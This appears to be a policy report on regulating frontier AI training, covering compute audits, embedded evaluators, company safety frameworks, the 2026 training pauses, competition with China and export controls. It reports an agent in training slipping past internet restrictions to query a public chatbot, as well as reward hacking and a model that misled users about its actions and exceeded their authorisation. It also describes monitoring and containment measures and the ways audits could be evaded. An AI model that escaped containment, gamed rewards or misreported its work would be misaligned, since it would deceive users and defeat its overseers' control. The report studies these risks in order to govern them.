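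An auditor can still compare a data centre's capacity with the work its owner has declared. Suppose the centre holds 20,000 chips that can each perform 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, and they achieve 40% of that speed. In 90 days they could perform about 6.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If the declared jobs add up to 4 × 10<sup>25</sup>, the remainder is enough for two undeclared runs of 10<sup>25</sup>. But if the chips achieved 30% of their top speed, the remainder would be too small for even one. The auditor therefore needs to know what fraction of their top speed the chips achieved, and readings of their power consumption would help to estimate it.

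*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between checking that the declared work was what the company claimed and checking that the company did no undeclared work. To check the declared work, an auditor can repeat part of the training. The company saves copies of the model during training, along with the data used between one copy and the next. The auditor picks a stretch at random, runs it again and sees whether the result matches the next copy. To check for undeclared work, the auditor has to account for all the chips in known data centres and look for undeclared data centres.

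Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways of checking compliance. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that record signs of activity such as power use. The others are whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence work. The technical methods could in principle produce precise results without exposing a company's secrets, but many of the tools don't exist yet, and Baker and colleagues expect that people will be able to evade them until substantial research has been done. But they were considering governments determined to hide violations. A domestic regulator that can enter a building, demand documents and fine the owner has an easier job.

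Chip sales can help a regulator find undeclared data centres, since a buyer of tens of thousands of specialised chips has to put them somewhere. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes going further by making access to the newest chips conditional on accepting oversight. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a developer could respond by splitting a training run between several ordinary-looking sites. One countermeasure is to limit how fast chips can exchange data, because large training runs require chips to exchange much more data than answering customers does. But reinforcement learning needs less communication between chips than pretraining, so a developer could spread it across sites more easily.

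*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes the most intrusive checks. This draft treaty would put inspectors in declared data centres and monitor chip use continuously, with the aim of preventing large-scale training altogether. A rule that lets companies train once they have met certain conditions could work with much lighter checks, because most companies would have a reason to declare their training runs.

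Whistleblowers can alert a regulator to an illegal run without any new technology. If 200 employees know about the run and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is about 87%. If only 20 know, it is about 18%. Real employees influence one another, so these figures are only a guide, but they suggest why Baker and colleagues say that the value of whistleblowing depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. Automation could weaken this check by reducing the number of engineers who know about a run.

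### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-level access, could find out about a training run without waiting for an employee to report it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes them among its principles for legislation. Anthropic, which Amodei runs, has already admitted some voluntarily. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, though the company may ask it to remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture.

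In an earlier 11-week study, METR used such access to identify three unreleased Anthropic models whose training had finished between July and October 2026. A regulator relying on public releases would have had no reason to ask about them. But Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company had redacted a lot and that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the redacted details could help rivals go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

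That is a fair reason to keep the details of a model's architecture from the public, but not from a regulator. Those details presumably include the number of active parameters, and nobody can check an estimate of the model's training compute without it. A law would need to let evaluators report such facts confidentially.

The small size of the team is another weakness. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the examiners that regulators station in large banks, and Krell replied that banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of practice. Six people could probably confirm how many large training runs a company has under way, which is a narrow factual question, but they would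 struggle to judge every safeguard on every model as well.

Evaluators' independence is harder to secure while the AI companies set the terms. Anthropic pays its other embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, though it says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter asking that evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture doesn't appear to meet that standard, since Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. METR takes no money from AI companies, but critics have questioned its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors.

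Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the evaluators but thinks the companies are giving them less than the promised employee-like access, to protect their intellectual property. An evaluator who is refused a document under a voluntary arrangement can only complain, whereas a regulator could treat the refusal as a violation.

### Whether a licence could be enforced

All of these checks face Kapoor and Narayanan's objection that enforcing a licence would take more and more surveillance as training became cheaper. They also argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that the know-how was already too widespread to contain, and that even a licence limited to the most powerful models would require extraordinary powers unless every capable developer complied voluntarily.

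Kapoor and Narayanan's main example was Falcon, which its developers trained on 384 chips for 60 days. At the hourly prices they quote, training cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million before bulk discounts. No regulator could keep track of everyone with that much money. But Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that frontier models now cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A company that spends that much has investors, suppliers, a large staff and enormous buildings, and it wants to sell the result. It would struggle to train in secret for long, and it has a lot to lose if a regulator catches it.

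Evasion by a well-known company is therefore more likely than a secret frontier laboratory. The company might leave an internal model out of its reports or describe a large reinforcement learning run as routine research. A regulator can investigate this with records, interviews and on-site evaluators, without monitoring every computer in the country.

Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about time is stronger. They estimate that a licence would gain a few years at most, which is about right for any fixed level of capability. Suppose a model costs $500 million to train today and the cost of matching it falls threefold each year. That cost drops to $10 million after about 3.6 years and $1 million after 5.7. If it falls sixfold each year, it reaches those levels after 2.2 and 3.5 years.

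A regulator could raise the threshold as the frontier advances, so that it always has only a handful of companies to inspect. But it would then stop requiring permission for models that had seemed dangerous enough to need it a few years earlier. A fixed threshold would still legally cover those models, but eventually the regulator could not realistically find everyone who trained one.

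## Conditions that developers have placed on their own training

Developers can also choose to delay a training run. Several have published rules for when they would do so, and OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed runs in 2026.

### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's own set of rules for dangerous models. The company picks the abilities that worry it, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, sets a threshold for each, and decides which safeguards a model past that threshold needs. It then tests its models against the thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares three developers' policies, all of which set conditions for halting both development and deployment if the safeguards are inadequate.

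Under an early arrangement between OpenAI and Microsoft, their joint Deployment Safety Board had to approve any model above a certain level of ability before either company deployed it. GPT-4 was the first model it reviewed. OpenAI explained in October 2023 that the board did not consider whether to train a model.

In its September 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which applied to training, Anthropic promised to delay development that might be dangerous and sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each higher level. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework set one threshold for deployment and another for further training, and Zvi welcomed this separation in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, when a Google DeepMind model reaches an alert threshold, internal bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council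 review and approve a response plan. This process alone does not guarantee that training will halt.

In August 2026, OpenAI paused jobs involving Astra because of a possible "Critical" rating under its framework. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023, because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds. OpenAI presents the rewrite as part of a general tightening, and it may well be one, but the company is also free to loosen the thresholds when its models reach them.

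### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic let one condition on training lapse. In 2023 it promised to define ASL-4, including tests that would give early warning of it, before training any ASL-3 model. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections in May 2025 without having published those tests. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Anthropic also said its current policy did define the abilities that would put a model at ASL-4.

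The change of 24 February 2026 was much larger. Under the third version of the policy, Anthropic would not stop developing a model it classed as dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. The company cited the speed of AI development and the lack of agreement on federal regulation. It had hoped that its policy would spread to other companies and then into law, but this had only partly happened. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written frameworks, and California and New York had put the idea into legislation, but there was still no consensus on how dangerous particular models were, especially in biology.

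The argument for the exception is reasonable. If criminals can already use a rival's equally capable model, holding back a second one protects few people and loses the cautious company customers. This is the marginal-risk comparison that each company can make for itself, and it has the same flaw. If every developer adopted the exception, the least cautious one would in effect decide for all the others.

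Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change at Anthropic, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gives the company credit for announcing in advance that it would not keep its promises. He still considers them broken because people had relied on them. He expects that companies and governments will now find it harder to trust each other's promises.

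Anthropic now publishes goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, one of which directly concerned malicious use. In February 2026 the company set out to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers that would match the combined efforts of everyone in its bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. The goal was demanding and had a test of success, but Anthropic did not make any training run wait for it and decided for itself whether it had succeeded.

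### OpenAI's safety cases for reinforcement learning

OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026 come closer to a condition on training. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. It counted training and fine-tuning as development. OpenAI applies this idea to frontier RL runs and divides its guidelines into technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents.

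The technical safeguards start with the training tasks. During reinforcement learning, a model can sometimes earn a high score by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking, and rewarding this teaches it to cheat more. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI wants AI agents and human reviewers to clean up the training data, and automated graders to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. The graders should not have access to the model's step-by-step reasoning, because otherwise the model might learn to write reasoning that scores well, and the people monitoring it could no longer trust what they read.

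The developer then measures the model's behaviour. Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* lists alignment tests outside training, analysis of earlier runs and worst-case stress tests. OpenAI also recommends tracking whether the model recognises that it is being tested, and setting thresholds that would block a run. These thresholds are the closest thing in the guidelines to a pass mark, though each developer would choose its own.

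OpenAI recommends testing containment by using saved copies of the model in training to attack the sandboxes and every service the model could touch, so that staff can find and close the gaps. It also recommends storing agents' transcripts where they can't be changed later, and monitoring agents live to catch as many misaligned actions as possible.

Before the run continues, the guidelines call for critics inside the company to argue against it in pre-mortems, in which they assume that the project has already failed and explain what went wrong. This should help correct the optimism of a team that wants its run to go ahead. The case then goes to the head or vice-president of the research group, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each should be able to veto the run, according to Yang (2026) in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report for the Chinese technology site DoNews. The leaders in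 charge of the run should also answer in their performance reviews for the safety case and the response to any incident.

Training should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. This guards against neglect but not bad judgement. OpenAI's staff, for example, responded to the alarm of 27 June but let the run continue.

A rule that OpenAI introduced in August deals better with that case. Help Net Security reported that when monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the teams responsible are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule covers all RL training and tests with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. California says the run of 20 September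 continued for two hours after OpenAI detected an escape. If that is right and the rule applied to that run, staff did not follow it, which is a good argument for having software pause runs instead.

OpenAI wants developers to look for the root cause of an incident, trace everything they have made with the misaligned model's output, and publish what they learn. Zvi would also count failed attempts as incidents, whether a safeguard stopped them or the model gave up. Otherwise a company could report few incidents because its sandbox had contained the model so far, even though the model kept trying to escape.

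The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reported that OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. In November OpenAI said that it conducts frontier training without live internet access, which is a stricter rule than relying on each sandbox to remain secure.

The guidelines would do little about malicious customers, because their technical safeguards mainly address what a model might do on its own and do not cover deployment. The imaginary company could have an excellent safety case in May, before the classifiers meant to stop a terrorist in October existed.

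### Whether a safety case can carry the weight

OpenAI admits that it can't yet make safety cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), academics who study safety-critical systems, are also critical, and in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* they want to rethink the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI. In their definition, a safety case concerns whether a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

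That definition fits a training run badly. The system changes every day, so evidence gathered on Monday may not apply to Friday's model. The context can also change when agents find a route that the engineers didn't know about. Suppose OpenAI had written a safety case in the spring of 2026 claiming that its sandboxes cut agents off from the internet. It could have supported the claim with network diagrams and break-in test results, but the claim would still have been false by 26 May. A safety case for training would need a rule for when evidence expires, such as requiring new containment tests whenever the model reaches a new level of hacking ability.

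Zvi objects partly to who decides, and would give vetoes to the board and technical staff as well so that the decision doesn't rest with one level of management. He also worries about listing risks one by one, presumably because a list that looks complete can leave out the risk that matters. He thinks the full set of practices would be a great improvement, but not a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

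Sean Heelan, whom Zvi quotes, thinks OpenAI assumes that its RL must go ahead and then tries to minimize incidents. He thinks a company should train only if it can guarantee that it won't interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses, however hard that is to guarantee. Zvi would accept some damage if OpenAI could easily pay for it and did. On either view, documents alone are not enough, because a company can complete a safety case and still impose a risk that outsiders haven't accepted.

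Outside reviewers could help. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its models during training and internal use, alongside its own safety cases. Apollo's assignment gives a good idea of what the claims in such a case look like. Six of its staff have four months to assess whether:

- training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions,
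- strong tests fail to bring out such behaviour,
- models have not attempted it during internal use,
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Zvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Zvi considers this a real step forward, but less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

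### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI published its guidelines during the second of two pauses in its own training. In August 2026 it halted RL for two weeks on models it meant to deploy, and it held back its largest planned run for longer. Altman gave a broader reason than the Hugging Face break-in or the early results for Astra. He says in EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* that progress had sped up considerably and that the company had committed to intervene if its models' abilities began to outpace its ability to make them safe.

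Smaller training runs continued during the pause, partly to produce evidence about whether the large one would be safe. OpenAI also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any job that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It later provided a more limited way to run these jobs and assessed each one before letting it resume.

The second pause came in late September, after an agent in training used a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions to query a public chatbot. This time OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, eleven days after the incident, with the models disconnected from the internet. The company had spent part of August hardening its research environments and had judged that training could safely resume, but within weeks that judgement proved too optimistic. The company had a reason to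 want the work finished quickly, though an outside inspector might have made the same mistake.

OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which sometimes misled users about what it had done and went beyond what they had authorised. However, OpenAI said that the model was not among those whose training it had paused, and that it hoped to put the same base model through further RL.

### Anthropic's delay

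On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He had argued in his first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks can keep up. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, no incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

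Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes how the company is using the delay. It is moving more than 100 employees to safety projects, on top of dozens who had already moved, and has set up highly restricted computing clusters to make its weights harder to steal. It is also improving its pretraining data and RL environments and replacing outside software with its own. It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That total is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, but thieves could presumably have used some of them if training had begun on schedule.

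This delay is more like the rule considered in this report than any other restraint shown in 2026. Anthropic set a higher standard, applied it before pretraining, and delayed the run until the company could meet it. The standard partly concerns malicious use, because someone who steals the weights can remove any refusals the model later learns. The company chose measures it could take without having the new model, such as securing clusters and cleaning data.

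A separate hold on releases is more directly about misuse. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Amodei's essay announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which are both more hostile, add that the hold will last until Anthropic gets better at detecting misuse, though Tech Trenches says it covers only some newer models. Anthropic therefore treats weak detection of misuse as a reason to withhold a model from the public, while its conditions for starting to train one concern security and alignment. This division is sensible because classifiers need a trained model to work with.

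Anthropic has also begun to wait 14 days before letting any newly trained model that advances the frontier do research on more capable successors. Amodei calls this an experiment. He wants to prevent recursive self-improvement from accelerating beyond people's control, and to give them time to study a model before it helps build the next. Work on safety, security and alignment is exempt. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work is exempt. The distinction can be hard to make, because research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, could count as alignment but would also make the model more useful for research.

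Tech Trenches also doubts that outsiders can verify the delay, since nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and the company alone decides when the work is good enough. The only evidence of the delay comes from Anthropic's own documents. One is a share prospectus filed on 26 October, in which the company told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new base model "for more than a month" to protect the weights from theft. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone some date. METR's researchers inside Anthropic might be able to confirm when pretraining starts.

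### Common limits and the other developers

A company that waits alone gives its rivals time to catch up. Hours after Amodei published his essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits that would apply to everyone. OpenAI complained that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards, and said that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". If rivals had to stop at the same point, stopping would put each at less of a disadvantage.

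Altman and Brockman want demonstrated safeguards at successive thresholds of ability and a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Developers could relax that limit as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman argue that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding.

OpenAI doesn't say how anyone would enforce the limits or what part governments would play. Altman and Brockman say that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but they don't name a body that could make that decision. Their first condition concerns how well people can monitor a model, and they mention reducing opportunities for misuse by third parties only as one aim of the standards. A model that is easy to jailbreak could therefore still meet the first condition if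 people can monitor it well.

Other companies have mostly offered support in principle. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed Amodei's September proposal, as Altman did. According to Zvi, Google also plans to found a standards body with OpenAI and Anthropic by early 2027, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Neither Meta nor xAI is among the planned founders. Google's support has apparently not slowed its products, since Freedom Bunker counts four frontier models in the Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November. No comparable pause in training by Google, Meta or xAI is publicly known.

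### Self-restraint as evidence for a rule

The pauses of 2026 are good evidence that conditions on training can work. OpenAI stopped large runs while keeping smaller ones going, assessed jobs one at a time and restarted them. Anthropic postponed pretraining without abandoning the model. Neither company needed to predict exactly what its next model could do. The pauses are weaker evidence that a strict legal standard would work, because both companies chose conditions they expected to meet within weeks, and a regulator might require something that takes a year.

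Conditions that developers place on their own training are poor evidence that a law is unnecessary. In February, Anthropic gave up a written promise to pause, and in November it held back a training run that no promise required it to delay, so its published commitments did not reliably predict its behaviour. Amodei says in his second essay that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But Zvi points out that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks he would notice this in time. Amodei himself accepts that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

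A legal duty would matter most when a company's own judgement and interests favour going ahead. Suppose a company has promised to secure its weights before January, and in December a rival releases a better model. Its managers can revise a voluntary policy and start training on time, perhaps explaining the change in a blog post, whereas a law would require them to persuade someone with no financial stake in the company.

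## Effects on competition, rivals abroad and research

OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed training in 2026 without knowing whether their rivals would do the same. A legal condition on training would remove that uncertainty within one country, but foreign developers would remain free to continue. It could also make it harder for new companies to start developing frontier models and postpone any benefits from the delayed models.

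### Waiting alone and waiting together

StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's remark that six weeks is "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In a comment on that post, RogerDearnaley explains why a developer that takes the danger seriously might still refuse to stop. Suppose the developer thinks there is an 80% chance of a good outcome if it moves fast, and a 60% chance if a rival does. If it stops alone, the rival takes the lead and the chance falls to 60%. So the developer carries on, even though it believes it is running a 20% risk of disaster.

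A second developer can make the same calculation about the first, and then both race, although they can't both be the safer one. If a rule that slowed everyone raised the chance of a good outcome to, say, 90%, each should prefer the rule to winning the race.

The penalty for delaying alone may be smaller than companies fear. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay, according to WPXI. This is weak evidence, because The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* noted that the shares were recovering from a fall the week before. The delay was also only partial. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reported that Amodei acknowledged smaller-scale research had continued and would make up for some of the lost time.

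Amodei also thinks that caution can give a company advantages, in what he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Zvi likes this approach but worries that some candidates praise a practice because they want the job. The approach probably works better for practices that take little effort, such as publishing a risk report, than for holding back a training run while a rival catches up.

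A rule that applied to every company would delay some more than others. A company that had already secured its weights could start training in January, while a less careful rival might have to wait until March. The rule would therefore reward early preparation, whereas a company that waits voluntarily lets less careful rivals get ahead.

### The charge that large companies would write the rules

If meeting the conditions cost $50 million a year regardless of a company's size, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but 10% for one that earns $500 million. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, makes a similar argument against Amodei's proposals. According to Freedom Bunker, he thinks rules designed for companies that can afford large legal teams would let incumbents write the rules and shut out everyone else.

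Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, focuses more on who would do the checking. It predicts that the outside auditors would come from a network of organisations tied to Anthropic, its founders and investors, and effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much work on AI risk. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, also reports a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside Anthropic.

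The usual answer to concerns about competition is to exempt companies below a threshold, such as the $500 million of AI revenue in Anthropic's proposal. This protects a business that builds products on somebody else's model. It does much less for a start-up that wants to compete at the frontier, which would have to cross the threshold to succeed. A company just below the threshold might also prefer to sell itself to a larger one that already has a compliance department. Phasing in the duties as a company grows would reduce both problems.

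According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei's proposals would also leave companies liable for harm even if they followed the new rules, and would let states pass stricter rules than the federal government. A self-interested incumbent would normally want protection from both, so the proposals are harder to explain as simple self-protection, though they could still benefit Anthropic.

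How the rule works matters more than the motives behind it. Letting an official grant or refuse licences at will gives well-connected companies an advantage, whereas a published test, such as keeping a team of hired intruders away from the weights for a month, lets a newcomer pass on merit. Banning auditors with financial or family ties to the companies they assess would answer much of Hot Air's complaint.

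We can only guess how many competitors a licence would keep out, because there is no record of licensed frontier training to examine. The precedents that Anderljung and colleagues cite, for medicines, experimental aircraft and pathogens, show that governments can license risky development, but not how a licence would affect an industry that already has only a handful of leading firms. The claim that a floor would protect small firms is also untested.

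### How far behind the rivals are

InfoCom reports that Donald Trump has argued for lighter rules by citing the danger that China will catch up. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agrees with him. Amodei also acknowledges the danger. He says American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and he rejects a general pause partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

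Independent estimates fit his range fairly well, though they tend towards its lower end. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch dates models by their public release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this understates the American lead by about two months, because American companies often use their best models internally for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

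The gap between closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download, looks smaller. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the gap since January 2026 at four months, slightly wider than in October 2025. The gap seems larger when measured in points. Epoch AI compares the average difference of 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

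The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, trailed the best closed models at hacking by 4 to 7 months. It matched a closed model from February 2026 on narrow tasks, but only one from November 2025 on long simulated attacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

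Six weeks is about 1.4 months, so Anthropic's delay looks quite different depending on which gap it is set against:

| Comparison | Source | Gap | Six weeks as a share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| American companies and Chinese models | Amodei, quoted by StanislavKrym | 6 to 12 months | 12 to 23% |
| American and Chinese models, average since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 months | 20% |
| Closed and open models, overall | Epoch AI | 4 months | About a third |
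| Closed and open models, hacking | AI Security Institute | 4 to 7 months | 20 to 35% |
| Closed and open models, hacking | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months | 20 to 23% |

These gaps are all approximate. Interconnects AI points out that Epoch and CAISI both test models in simple, standard set-ups, without the coding software that the models learned to use in training. The measured gaps may therefore differ from those that programmers or criminals would notice when using the models.

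A one-time delay also sets companies back much less than a recurring one. Suppose a rule delayed American companies by six weeks on every generation of models, with two generations a year, and foreign rivals didn't slow down. The American companies would lose 12 weeks a year and use up a seven-month lead in about two and a half years. They would lose less time if they could prepare for the next check while finishing the current model.

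### Rivals that follow closely

If the limits slowed American developers, Chinese developers would probably slow down somewhat too. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers keep up with less effort because they are following others. They distil American models, learn from published ideas and buy specialised training data after its price has fallen. ChinaTalk estimates that without these advantages Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind American ones.

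Part of that estimate comes from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. It calculates that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. It thinks distillation closes about half of that lead, or 6.5 months, though there is little evidence for measuring the effect.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a limit on computing would shorten the American lead. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if the lead depends on the logarithm of the ratio, each doubling adds 13 ÷ 4, or about 3.3 months. If American companies gave up half their computing, they would keep an eightfold advantage and a lead of about 9.8 months before distillation. Distillation would reduce that lead to about 4.9 months if it still recovered half of it, or to about 3.3 months if it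 recovered a fixed 6.5 months. Either way, American companies would stay ahead, but by less than the 6.5 months they would have without the limit.

ChinaTalk is more confident about delays in release. If American companies held each new model back for six extra months, Chinese developers would get new models to learn from about six months later, and the balance might hardly change. Unlike a release delay, a condition on training would slow the American company's own progress, but it would also delay the model that followers hope to copy. A six-week delay in training should therefore shorten the company's lead by less than six weeks.

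Some conditions might even widen the lead. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data available to distillers by 90 to 99%. OpenAI says its testers' success at recovering a model's hidden reasoning has fallen from 54% to under 1%. These are the companies' own figures. Rivals can also train on the code that a model writes and the actions it takes, which customers have to see. ChinaTalk describes resellers who offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and a campaign of 151 million exchanges that it attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba. Still, better protection against distillation and theft would hinder both criminals and commercial followers.

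It is less clear how much harm losing some of the lead would do. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks which capabilities the lead is supposed to be in, how large it must be, and how a slight advantage in models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. Zvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei allows, especially in the ability to push the frontier much further rather than just catch up with it.

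Which country leads in AI is only indirectly relevant to malicious use, because criminals want the most useful model they can get, wherever it comes from. A secret Chinese model might concern a defence ministry but be no help to criminals, who might gain a great deal from a weaker model they can download.

### Export controls

Amodei would pair domestic limits with measures to slow China. According to InfoCom, he argues that tighter export controls would help preserve the American lead and so give companies room to develop models more carefully. He wants to stop shipments of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to end remote access from China to data centres elsewhere. Anthropic's underlying argument is that democracies have a substantial lead in computing, but Chinese laboratories are not far behind in model quality.

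By the rough calculation above, controls that doubled the American advantage from 16-fold to 32-fold would add about 3.3 months to the lead, more than twice the time lost to a six-week delay. But the doubling would take time, because Chinese developers would keep the chips they already had. Controls also don't affect models that anyone can already download.

Amodei and OpenAI support three bills in Congress, according to The Business Times. The bills would require closer tracking of AI chips sold abroad, restrict China's purchases of chipmaking equipment and ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised version that would make a ban on the most advanced chips permanent and extend it to remote access.

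Recent policy has been looser than the bills. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments. In November the department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres in other countries.

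*The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion column in the Hindustan Times, defends that overseas access as a sensible trade-off. It argues that the access drew Chinese business away from China's own chip factories and may have let the United States see what Chinese developers were doing in friendly countries. The column favors building long-term leadership over getting the most out of a temporary lead. But it also mentions a Reuters report that tighter controls on chips and distillation were visibly slowing Chinese progress within weeks.

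Chip export controls could give an American company more room to delay this winter but also strengthen Chinese chipmakers over the next decade, so they would suit a short delay better than a permanent slowdown. The companies that favour controls have a commercial interest in weaker competitors, as Nvidia does in selling chips.

### What a few months are worth

If anyone can soon download a comparable model, a limit on closed models mainly delays malicious use. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, considered whether to restrict open-weight models in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). After receiving 332 public comments, it concluded that the evidence was not enough to show either that such restrictions were justified or that they never would be.

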